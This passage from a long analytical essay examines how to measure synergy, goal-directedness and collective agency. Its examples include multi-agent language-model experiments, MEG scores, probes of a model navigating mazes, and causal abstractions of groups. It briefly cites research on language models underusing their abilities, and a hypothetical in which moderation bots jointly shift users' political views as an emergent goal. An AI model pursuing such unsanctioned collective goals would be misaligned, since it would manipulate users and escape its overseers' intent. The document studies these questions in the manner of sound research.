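where $X_{k,t}$ is the state of member $k$ at time $t$. It is the information that the signal carries about its own future, minus the sum of what each member carries about that future. A positive score indicates synergy, information that several parts give jointly and that no part gives alone.

Imagine many pairs of colleagues, each of whom works either at home or in the office. Half of the pairs are together today and half are apart. Tomorrow, each pair stays together or apart as it is today, but a coin toss decides who goes where. The signal is whether the two are together. This is an exclusive-or (XOR) because it depends on whether exactly one of them is in the office. Today's signal predicts tomorrow's perfectly, which provides 1 bit of information. Knowing where just one colleague is today doesn't help predict tomorrow's signal,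 so each colleague's location provides 0 bits. The score is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 bit.

Now suppose the two colleagues in each pair always work in the same place and never move, with half the pairs at home and half in the office. If the signal is the pair's location, it again carries 1 bit about its own future. Each colleague's location also carries that bit, so the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. These two are at least as well coordinated as the first pair, but their score is negative because they carry redundant information, which the formula subtracts once for each colleague. Ten identical colleagues would score 1 − 10 = −9 bits.

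A low score therefore can't rule out synergy. In a simulated flock of ten birds, Rosas and colleagues found a positive score when the birds kept a moderate distance from each other. When the birds didn't avoid each other and circled a slowly moving centre, the score was negative, mostly because each bird's position alone predicted where the centre would be. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for this overlap in steps. The first step adds back the information that all $n$ members share, multiplied by $n - 1$. For the ten identical colleagues this gives −9 + 9 = 0, which seems right because they have neither synergy nor "negative synergy". The correction requires choosing among several definitions of shared information.

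A positive score can also mislead, because it can appear when the parts don't interact. Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers who have nothing to do with each other, and the correlation between each customer's balance in one month and the next is 0.9. Take the total of all the balances as the signal. If the balances follow normal distributions, the total carries about 1.2 bits of information about its own future, while the information each account carries about that future adds up to only about 0.6 bits. The score is the difference, about +0.6 bits. This is correct by the definition of synergy, since the total carries more information than the accounts do one at a time, but it doesn't make the customers a system. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) reports the same result in physics, where large systems had positive scores even with all interaction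 turned off. It concludes that the size of the score is not a level of emergence.

### Ten language models and a hidden number

Riedl's experiment used a guessing game that Robert Goldstone and colleagues had designed for people. Ten agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each name a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate. They don't know how many others there are or what the others guessed, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents who all reason alike will usually fail. If all ten name the same number, for example, the total can be 200 or 210 but not 203, so to hit a target of 203 at least one agent has to guess differently from the rest.

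Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The first explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. For example, one agent reasoned that others might round the midpoint up, so it rounded down.

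Success rates did not differ significantly among the three conditions. With the third prompt, however, more groups had agents who kept to distinct roles, such as guessing consistently high or low, and the combined guesses of any three agents carried information about the group's next error. With the other two prompts, this information was indistinguishable from zero. The third agent in each trio added almost no information beyond that from the best pair, so the agents had aligned in a fairly simple way, with no sign of a complex three-way pattern.

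The third prompt, which told agents to think about each other, clearly increased alignment but, if anything, reduced synergy. The evidence for a positive score, as defined above, was overwhelming with the plain prompt and only modest with the third (p = 0.02). Riedl also measured synergy between pairs of agents and found a significant amount in 37% of the groups with the plain prompt, compared with 18% of the groups with the third.

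Riedl then examined whether synergy helped groups win. Groups that win early leave less data, so this analysis used only the first ten rounds and adjusted for the 23% of groups that had finished before then. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their combination did (p = 0.014), and each raised the benefit of the other by 27%. This makes sense in the game, because the agents need to respond to the same feedback in the same direction but by different amounts. There is also weaker evidence (p = 0.053) that the third prompt improved results indirectly by raising early synergy, but this is hard to reconcile with the lower synergy in those groups over the full game.

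### Few significant groups, one overwhelming result

When Riedl tested the 600 groups one at a time, only about 3.5% (21 groups) had a significant score on the group-level test. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 5% (30 groups) should pass by chance even if no group had synergy. Yet when Riedl pooled the evidence from all the groups, the p-value was below $10^{-16}$.

Both figures can be right. Riedl pooled the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms, so many slightly low values can produce a very low pooled p-value even if none is very low alone. If every one of 600 groups had a p-value of 0.25, none would be significant alone, but the pooled p-value would be about $10^{-17}$. Most likely, a weak effect is spread over many groups.

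However, a small error that pushes every group in the same direction would produce the same pattern. Riedl obtained each p-value by comparing the real guesses with shuffled ones. If shuffling slightly lowers the score for a reason unrelated to coordination, pooling 600 groups will make that small difference highly statistically significant. The bank example shows that such a reason is possible, because Riedl's signal is also a total, the sum of the guesses minus the target.

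Riedl knew of such problems and ran many checks. Scores stayed above zero after subtracting what a naive agent, which halves the range each time, would have guessed. But in the first ten rounds alone, the pooled result was significant only for the third prompt. The pairwise measure also gave a positive result only for the third prompt when guesses were sorted into three levels instead of two and the naive agent was the baseline. By that measure the plain prompt produces no synergy, although it produces the most by another method.

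Riedl repeated the game with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt. The pooled group-level test was significant for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3, but not for Llama 3.1 8B or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed, while Gemini's groups won more often than those of the other three models. A second test did find positive scores for Gemini under two of the prompts. Qwen3's agents got stuck in endless reasoning about the inconsistent feedback and what the other agents were doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess when in doubt.

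The 3.5% figure matters more to someone judging a single organisation, because nobody can rerun a company's history 200 times. If the group-level test rarely detects synergy in a single group of ten agents playing a game designed to require it, a "not significant" result for one company would be almost uninformative.

### The dispute over how to count synergy

Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" too loosely even to disagree properly. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about the outcomes that matter for its task. To test this, researchers would split the information that the members carry about an outcome into what one member alone provides, what several provide redundantly, and what they provide only together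 (the synergy).

The split is not unique. For two members there are three equations and four unknowns, so someone has to define one of the quantities. Suppose a vault opens only if two people both turn their keys, and each does so half the time, independently. Their two choices together carry 0.81 bits of information about whether the vault opens, and each choice alone carries 0.31. Riedl's score subtracts the parts from the whole, which leaves 0.19 bits. A common definition treats the smaller of the two individual amounts as redundant, which makes the synergy 0.50 bits. Riedl and Rosas work through a third definition, in which synergy is the most that one could reveal about the vault without revealing anything about either key, and it gives 0.31 bits.

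All three numbers are positive, so there is at least some synergy under each definition. Riedl and Rosas accept that no definition is best for every purpose, because some of the properties people want are incompatible. They recommend stating which definition was used and trying a second one. The result also depends on which variables are treated as the parts. *Greater than the parts* (2021) shows that the one bit of synergy in an XOR becomes information from a single source when the same system is described with different variables. For the colleagues, we would record "together or apart" and "where the first one is" instead of two locations.

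Some critics prefer simpler measures. Riedl and Rosas reply that these mix up synergy and redundancy, and that their framework is useful as a vocabulary even where nobody can calculate the full split, which becomes unmanageable at about six variables. The vocabulary does clear up a confusion about "well integrated", which can mean that everyone works toward the same thing or that everyone contributes something different. The two have opposite weaknesses. If one of the redundant colleagues falls ill, the other still has all the information, but none is left if one of the XOR pair does.

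Other parts of the argument are less convincing. Riedl and Rosas discuss an experiment in which people using an AI system improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone. The AI may only have reminded them of things they already knew, but Riedl and Rosas answer that this would still be synergy by definition, because the knowledge appears only when person and machine work together. That is consistent, but by the same reasoning a hint from a crossword dictionary is synergistic too. They also warn that if the members' own contributions add up to nothing, a positive score reflects only the group signal. This can't be right as a general rule, because it would disqualify the XOR pair, the textbook example of synergy.

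Their most useful advice for practical cases is to intervene. Synergy in recorded data is a pattern of prediction, so it doesn't show what would happen if something changed. Riedl's experiment assigned prompts to groups at random, so the prompts caused the differences in alignment. A company could change who reports to whom in a randomly chosen half of its teams and see whether the synergy changes too.

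### Integration without consciousness or goals

Phi began as a measure of consciousness, but a high value for a group does not show that the group is conscious. Researchers still dispute whether phi measures consciousness even in brains, and Engel and Malone used only rough approximations of it. They explain that, in a later version of the theory behind phi, when one system contains another, only the one with the highest phi can be conscious. Under that theory, if the internet together with its users were conscious, the users themselves would not be. Riedl says that synergy among agents is not a sign of consciousness or sophisticated thought, since it also arises in very simple systems.

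One such system is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns of cells move across the grid intact. Rosas and colleagues let two of these patterns collide on a grid of 225 cells, used the types of pattern present as the signal, and got a clearly positive score of 0.58. Yet the cells follow one fixed rule, and the patterns aren't pursuing a goal. Conversely, ten identical thermostats in one hall, all set to 20 degrees and switching at the same moment, are about as redundant as a group can be, but they still keep the hall at 20 degrees.

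## Testing whether behaviour is directed at a goal

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to reduce the difference between the current state and some other state. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) turned this into a criterion. A system has a purpose if its distance from a goal controls what it does next, which engineers call negative feedback. A target-seeking torpedo meets this criterion, but a clock doesn't, even though somebody built it for a purpose, because its movement leads to no final condition.

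Suppose one warehouse counts its boxes every evening and orders enough to get back to 500. Another orders 50 boxes every Monday and happens to sell about 50 a week, so its stock also stays near 500. We can tell them apart by removing 200 boxes from each. The first will then order 200 more than usual, while the second will still order 50 on Monday.

A system can have feedback and still miss its goal. In their 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with damage to the cerebellum whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths, until the water spills. A warehouse whose deliveries take a month can go wrong in the same way if it reorders every evening while the first order is still on a ship. The feedback criterion is also hard to apply to single actions. A snake strikes too fast to correct its aim, yet Rosenblueth and colleagues count the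 strike as purposeful while also suggesting that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback.

The best-known problem is a ball in a bowl. If someone pushes the ball up the side, it rolls back towards the bottom, so it seems to correct its own error. Rosenblueth and colleagues can best exclude the ball by their requirement of signals from the goal. The force on the ball depends on the slope beneath it and not on where the bottom is, so a slow ball that meets a dent halfway down will stay there. They could also call the ball's behaviour passive, because the ball doesn't supply the energy, but this test excludes too much, since they class a bird's soaring flight as passive too. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) makes the related point that a system organised around goals can pursue the same goal in different ways. If the warehouse's supplier closes, the manager can ring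 another one, but the ball has no other way to reach the bottom, and a thermostat whose heater is broken has no other way to warm the room.

### Goals as a way of predicting

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, judges whether a system has beliefs and wants by how well an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it has them, rather than by its mechanism. We can predict a system from its materials and the laws of physics (the physical stance), or by assuming that it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock (the design stance). In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever furthers those wants. Dennett holds that any system this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs.

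This is stricter than it sounds, because the strategy can fail. Dennett compares it with astrology, which is also a strategy for predicting people but, as far as anyone knows, doesn't work.

Still, Dennett applies the intentional stance even to clams, thermostats and lightning, which an electrician described as always wanting the best way to ground but sometimes getting tricked into second-best paths. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Describing them all as food-seeking therefore gives us information that the chemistry doesn't. A simple thermostat fails this condition because one switch explains everything it does. An encyclopedia could pass, because many activities protect its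 articles without sharing a mechanism. For example, a bot deletes insults by matching words, an editor corrects a date by checking a book, and an administrator locks a page during an election.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. A device, in their terms, is a rule that leads directly from what the system has observed and done to its next action. An agent is a goal together with the actions that would best achieve it, allowing for some mistakes. The observer works out how probable the actual behaviour is under each description and then applies Bayes' rule. If both descriptions start out equally likely, the result is

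$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{device})}.$$

Each side of the comparison is an average over many versions, such as different goals or different rules, so a description flexible enough to fit anything gets little credit for fitting what happened.

The test case was a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent description gave the triangle one of the balloons as its goal, while the device description had it react only to the square in front of it and its own last move. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable as the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than 200 million times as probable. The triangle could count as an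 agent without being competent, as it did when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon although the shortest path was 36.

In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. It looked like a device if the observer assumed it had one fixed goal, but very clearly like an agent if the observer allowed for occasional changes of goal. Assuming a fixed goal could just as easily make a company that abandons a strategy halfway through look like a device.

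The result also depends on which goals are on the list. The test classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the agent description was unlikely to fit. It also classified a triangle that moved at random as a device, with 92% probability. Random movement isn't much like a machine following a rule either, so "device" here only means that the device description fit less badly than the agent description.

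Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does. They contrast it with the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. This part only reacts to the board, but describing its mechanism would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

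### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a system's choices are predicted by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by assuming it chooses at random. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the system's decisions and the options it has in each.
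2. Choose a utility function for the outcomes.
3. For every average utility that the system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
4. Take whichever of these policies best predicts the real choices, and subtract how well random choice predicts them.

The third step allows for incompetent agents, since it includes policies that pursue the goal badly. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. For a single decision with $n$ options, this gives

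$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln\pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\ln\frac{1}{n}\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',s]}}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $\pi$ is the system's real policy and $\pi_\beta$ is the model of it. The model chooses at random when $\beta = 0$ and picks the better option more reliably as $\beta$ grows.

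In the example that MacDermott and colleagues use, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or the right with equal probability. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese is worth −1. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The model predicts this best when it also gives "towards" a probability of 0.8, which happens at $\beta=\ln 2$. Its average log-probability is then

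$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2\approx-0.50.$$

A coin toss gets $\ln 0.5\approx-0.69$, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, while one that moves at random scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. One decision by the 80% mouse is weak evidence, since 0.19 nats corresponds to odds of about 1.2 to 1. Twenty such decisions typically give odds of about 47 to 1.

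### The same calculation for an encyclopedia

Suppose half of the edits to an online encyclopedia are damaging and half are sound. The encyclopedia, including its editors and bots, reverts damaging edits and keeps sound ones, each with probability 0.8. Let the utility be +1 when it handles an edit correctly and −1 when it doesn't. The calculation is the same as for the mouse, with "correctly" in place of "towards the cheese", so the score is 0.19 nats per edit.

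We can test other goals on the same data, such as reverting as many edits as possible, which would give the encyclopedia +1 for every revert. The encyclopedia reverts half of all edits, so this goal predicts its choices no better than a coin toss and scores 0.

With a more realistic mix of edits, MEG can give a higher score to an encyclopedia that checks nothing than to one that checks its edits. Suppose that 90% of edits are sound and a rival encyclopedia keeps every edit without checking. The rival is correct 90% of the time and scores 0.37 nats, while the encyclopedia that checks its edits still scores only 0.19. This happens because MEG compares a system with random choice, and an encyclopedia that reverted edits at random would do badly. Changing the conditions corrects the problem. When half of the edits are damaging, the rival's score drops to 0 and the other encyclopedia's score stays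 at 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends on the situations in which an observer happens to see the system.

The score also doesn't show who has the goal, since one bot could be doing all the reverting. Judging whether the members act as one agent requires a separate test.

### Other ways to get a misleading score

A system that always avoids a goal gets the same MEG score as one that always pursues it, because both are as predictable from the utility function as a system can be. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, and so does an encyclopedia that keeps every damaging edit and reverts every sound one. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance would fix this, but they leave it out for simplicity. Anyone who reports a MEG score should also report whether the system did better or worse than chance.

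Systems of different sizes are hard to compare because the highest possible score grows with the number of decisions and options. A perfect mouse with one decision can't score above 0.69 nats, while our mediocre encyclopedia gets 193 nats from 1,000 edits. Dividing each score by its maximum gives 100% for the mouse and 28% for the encyclopedia. This compares more fairly how closely they follow their goals, but it hides that there is far more evidence about the encyclopedia.

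Easy goals produce low scores. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used a grid with a cliff, gusts of wind and a target area, and scored an optimal policy for each target size. The score fell as they widened the target from one square to several, because more policies would have done well by accident. Similarly, the claim that a firm wants to stay in business may be true but score close to zero in a good year, when almost any policy would keep the firm open.

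The most serious problem is having too many candidate goals. Suppose a committee settles ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. There are 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and for each one we can write a utility function that rewards exactly that sequence. One of these functions fits the committee's answers perfectly and gives the committee the maximum score of 6.9 nats, but it doesn't help predict the answer to an eleventh question. More generally, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that any deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best way to pursue some goal, given suitable beliefs. For example, a firm that loses money every year is perfectly rational if it believes that any other course would ruin it immediately and permanently.

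McGregor and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to tests like the one with the triangle and the balloons. But Orseau and colleagues have a reasonable defence, which is to give goals with long descriptions a low probability from the start. In the general version of their test, each extra bit in a goal's description halves its weight, so a goal that merely lists the system's actions gains nothing. MacDermott and colleagues instead let the utility function depend only on the consequences of the system's actions. A simpler precaution is to choose the goal using one year's decisions and calculate the score on the next year's. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can't yet identify which of the many possible goals is the natural one to ascribe.

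### Telling a weak goal from a weak ability

An encyclopedia may miss damaging edits because nobody cares or because the damage is hard to spot. MEG can't distinguish these. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the use that a system makes of the abilities it has:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{best performance its abilities allow}-\text{random performance}}.$$

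Suppose the invented encyclopedia's editors and bots get 90% of edits right when sorting a sample is their only task. In daily work they get 80% right, and they would get 50% right by choosing at random. GD is then (80 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.75. If they also got only 80% right on the sample, GD would be 1.

Everitt and colleagues applied this to language models from spring 2025, which are far weaker than today's. The models had to build towers from blocks whose heights they could only measure roughly. The researchers tested each skill separately, calculated how good the towers would be if the model used its skills fully, and compared this with the towers it actually built. Most models fell short, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only a little. The method suits organisations well, because they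 often have departments that perform well in an audit but badly in routine work. It requires an observer who can break the task into separate skills, and a result above 1 means that the observer underestimated the system's abilities.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked inside the system. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate text mazes to a goal square, and trained small programs called probes to reconstruct the model's map of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an imprecise map of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

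This is plausible, but the 58% calls for some caution. There are only four possible moves, so some mistakes will look correct on an inaccurate map by luck. Overall, the real maze predicted the moves better than the reconstructed maps did (about 87% against 82.5%). The maps explained more moves than the real maze only when the researchers accepted several possible positions for the model and the goal at once, which makes it easier for any move to count as correct. Altering the model's internal activity changed its behaviour only when the researchers altered all layers at once.

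The purely behavioural results are clearer. The model reached the goal in every run where it first had to fetch a key and open a door. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. "It wants to reach the goal square" therefore describes the model's behaviour well but incompletely, as a mission statement might describe a company's.

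Observers can also use cruder scales for systems that they can't put in a maze. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that grades how stable an AI system's goals are. At level 0, a system only reacts. At level 1, it can restate its goal but is easily diverted from it, and at level 2, it keeps the goal within a single context or over a short period. An observer could grade a committee in the same way by introducing a tempting distraction and checking the minutes to see whether the committee kept to its goal.

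### The objection that goals are in the observer's model

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their argument is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse looking for cheese might want a particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and one could also ask whether legally owning the cheese would satisfy it. A supermarket chain could want profit, profit this year, or profit without bad publicity, and in an ordinary year it would behave the same way in all three cases.

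They also point out that MEG assumes a single agent in surroundings that don't respond strategically. When two mice can watch each other, a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, and its behaviour makes sense only given what it expects the other mouse to do. Game theory has methods for this, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

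Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't reveal its goal either, since different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, but classifiers given the networks' weights did no better than chance at telling which task each had learned. A mouse may also be looking for something yellow without representing cheese at all, so that its goal partly depends on what is yellow around it. They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits someone's model of it, not a property of the system.

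Dennett had already answered a similar objection, in a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces. He argued that Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone would still miss patterns in human behaviour if they never treated people as having beliefs and desires. Those patterns are real, even though they are visible only from the intentional stance.

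This reply is right about the patterns, but it doesn't remove the observer's choices. Somebody has to choose the utility function and the variables, as well as the boundary. Once those are chosen, the result doesn't depend on the observer. Anyone who applies the two utility functions above to the invented encyclopedia will get 0.19 for dealing with edits correctly and 0 for reverting as many as possible. The problem of detail is also less serious than it looks, because goals that lead to the same behaviour in ordinary times lead to different behaviour under unusual conditions. For example, an observer could offer the supermarket chain a very profitable deal that would cause a scandal, and see what it does. There will always be finer distinctions left to test, as there are with people.

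The failed classifiers are weaker evidence because they had only a network's raw weights, and Arghal and colleagues got useful information from a network's activity during a task. The example of the two mice raises a bigger problem for anyone judging a company, because competitors react to everything the company does. A MEG score for its pricing holds only while competitors keep reacting as they did when the score was measured.

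Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and stick to suitable settings. But they would prefer to watch how groups of agents behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what goals any of the agents has.

### The objection that behaviour is not enough

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour then becomes the definition of agency. Behaviour can also mislead. The best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and two systems can behave alike for very different reasons.

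They propose a necessary condition based on how a system processes information. A Class I system reacts to its input and has no memory. A Class II system has memory but a fixed rule for using it. In a Class III system the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done:

$$T_{t+1}=G(T_t,R_t),$$

where $T_t$ is the rule at time $t$, $R_t$ is the system's response and $G$ is the way in which responses change the rule. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

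The classes are harder to apply than they seem. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I but list "bang-bang" thermostats, which also only switch on and off, under Class II. The thermostat in their simulation switches on a fixed schedule regardless of its input, so it has no feedback and would fail even the 1943 criterion.

Defenders of behavioural tests can also use the poker example. We can find out whether someone plays well by dealing them many hands and watching what they do with each, without examining how they think. The example does rule out judging from a single game. A test for goals also doesn't have to be a test for agency. AlphaGo's move-picking network doesn't change its own rule during a game, so it isn't an agent by this condition, but we can still predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win.

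Even so, MacDermott and colleagues agree that knowing the mechanism could help, because it might show which goals would persist if circumstances changed. They rely on behaviour mainly because neural networks are hard to read. Organisations are often easier, since they have minutes, budgets and written procedures. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, suggests checking whether a system's internal states change as beliefs should when new information arrives, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. A company's sales forecast could be one such internal state. If sales collapse and the forecast doesn't change, it isn't working as a belief. If the factory keeps ordering the same amount of steel after the forecast falls, something other than the forecast determines the orders.

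## Testing whether many agents act as one

A fishing cooperative has 300 members, each with their own goals, so a model with 300 agents may predict the cooperative's catch well. Saying that the cooperative itself wants to protect its fishing ground adds something only if a model with one agent predicts the catch about as well. A high MEG score isn't enough to show this, because the one-agent model's predictions should also hold when something changes.

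The smaller model is useful if it works, because calculating how 300 people will respond to each other can take a lot of computing, and an outsider often can't experiment on them. Some questions are also about groups themselves, such as how one country would react if another changed its policy.

### Abilities and goals that only the group has

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals. A group has an emergent capability if it can do something that no member can do alone. It has an emergent goal if assuming that goal predicts what the group does, even though no member has it. The paper's main example is a termite colony. A single termite may be unable to build a mound, and it may be unreasonable to model it as trying to. But the colony builds mounds very well, and assuming that it is trying to build one predicts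 much of its behaviour.

A group can do things that none of its members can do alone without having goals of its own. Suppose one AI program plans experiments, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third works out how to make them. Together they might design dangerous chemicals that none of them could design alone, but somebody may still have to tell them what to look for.

An emergent goal is harder to confirm. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network that together shift users' political views, although each bot only filters out unwanted content or tries to keep users engaged. The shift could be a goal of the group or just a side effect. One way to find out is to block the shift, for example by hiding political posts from some users, and see whether the bots start changing those users' views by another route. If they don't, the shift was probably a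 side effect. When Hammond and colleagues published their report in February 2025, they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The closest example they cite is a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that builds large structures without central coordination.

### Replacing many agents with one

Jørgensen and colleagues start from a causal game, which Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. A causal game is a diagram of what influences what, in which some variables are decisions and others measure how well each agent does. It also predicts what happens when someone changes a variable from outside. Such a change can show what the agents are trying to achieve only if they know about it in time to adjust their plans. Drivers can plan new routes if a city announces a bridge toll a month in advance, but if it closes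 the bridge without warning at 8 a.m., they will follow their old plans into a traffic jam.

The next ingredient is a rationality condition, which specifies the policies that an agent with a given utility function might adopt in each set of circumstances. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use best response, which means choosing a policy with the highest expected utility given what everyone else is doing. When everyone does this, they are in a Nash equilibrium. Something counts as an agent, relative to a utility function, if its policy meets the rationality condition in all circumstances.

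It is a *non-trivial* agent if its policy also differs between at least two sets of circumstances. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone had converted the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion, so the paper does count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

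Finally, the one-agent model has to be a valid causal abstraction of the detailed model, a simpler model that still predicts the same results when something changes. The condition is

$$P_{y}\big(\tau(V)\big)=P^{*}_{\omega(y)}\big(V^{*}\big).$$

Here $V$ stands for the variables of the detailed model and $V^*$ for those of the simple one. The function $\tau$ translates detailed outcomes into simple ones, such as turning eleven managers' votes into "the airline drops the route". The letter $y$ stands for a change in the detailed model, such as a new fuel tax, and $\omega$ translates it into a change in the simple model. The equation requires both models to give the same probabilities after the change. It must hold for every change that $\omega$ can translate, and when nothing changes.

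### A pair that forms an agent and a pair that doesn't

The actor and critic from reinforcement learning pass this test, although neither has reward as its goal. Suppose the actor can go left or right, and each direction leads to either a red room or a blue room. There is a 90% chance of a reward in the red room and a 10% chance in the blue one. Going left leads to the red room 20% of the time, and going right leads there 70% of the time. An accurate critic will predict an average reward of

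$$\text{left: } 0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1=0.26,\qquad \text{right: } 0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66,$$

so the actor goes right. If we swap the rewards of the two rooms and let the critic learn about it, its predictions become 0.74 for left and 0.34 for right, and the actor goes left. A single agent that wanted reward would make the same choices, and the proof by Jørgensen and colleagues covers any such probabilities.

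The proof resolves a puzzle about what such a system is trying to influence. Kenton and colleagues report that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had questioned a standard method for working out an AI system's incentives. If we draw the critic as the only agent, the method implies that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings or its reward, which is clearly wrong. Kenton and colleagues showed that the correct detailed diagram has two agents. They also drew a simpler diagram with one agent, which gave the right incentives, but they didn't explain why using it was legitimate, as the proof does.

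The one-agent model can't predict the effect of changing the critic, because it doesn't include the critic. If someone freezes the critic's predictions and then swaps the rewards, the actor will keep going right, even though that now earns a reward only 34% of the time. A publisher could have the same weakness. Suppose its analysts earn bonuses for accurate sales forecasts and its editors always buy the manuscript with the highest forecast. The publisher will act as though it wants sales, but only while the analysts keep up with readers' tastes.

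Two agents can also share a goal without forming one agent. Suppose two colleagues want to have lunch together but can't contact each other. Meeting at the Thai restaurant is worth 2 to each, meeting in the canteen is worth 1, and missing each other is worth 0. If each makes the best response to what they expect the other to do, they could meet at either place, since someone who expects the other to be in the canteen does best by going there. A single agent controlling both people would always choose the Thai restaurant. In their version of this example, Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair can be validly modelled as one agent if each member instead chooses as though the other will respond to that choice. So whether a group is an agent can depend on how its members reason about each other.

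### Two countries that pollute

To study groups whose members disagree, Jørgensen and colleagues model countries that decide how much to pollute. They give each country the utility function

$$U_c=A_cq_c-B_cq_c^2-D_cQ^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the country's own pollution and $Q$ is the total for all countries. $A_c$ measures how much the country gains from polluting, $B_c$ how quickly those gains run out, and $D_c$ how much the total harms it. If every country makes its best response to the others, then

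$$Q=\frac{\tfrac12\sum_c A_c/B_c}{1+\sum_c D_c/B_c},\qquad q_c=\frac{A_c}{2B_c}-\frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q.$$

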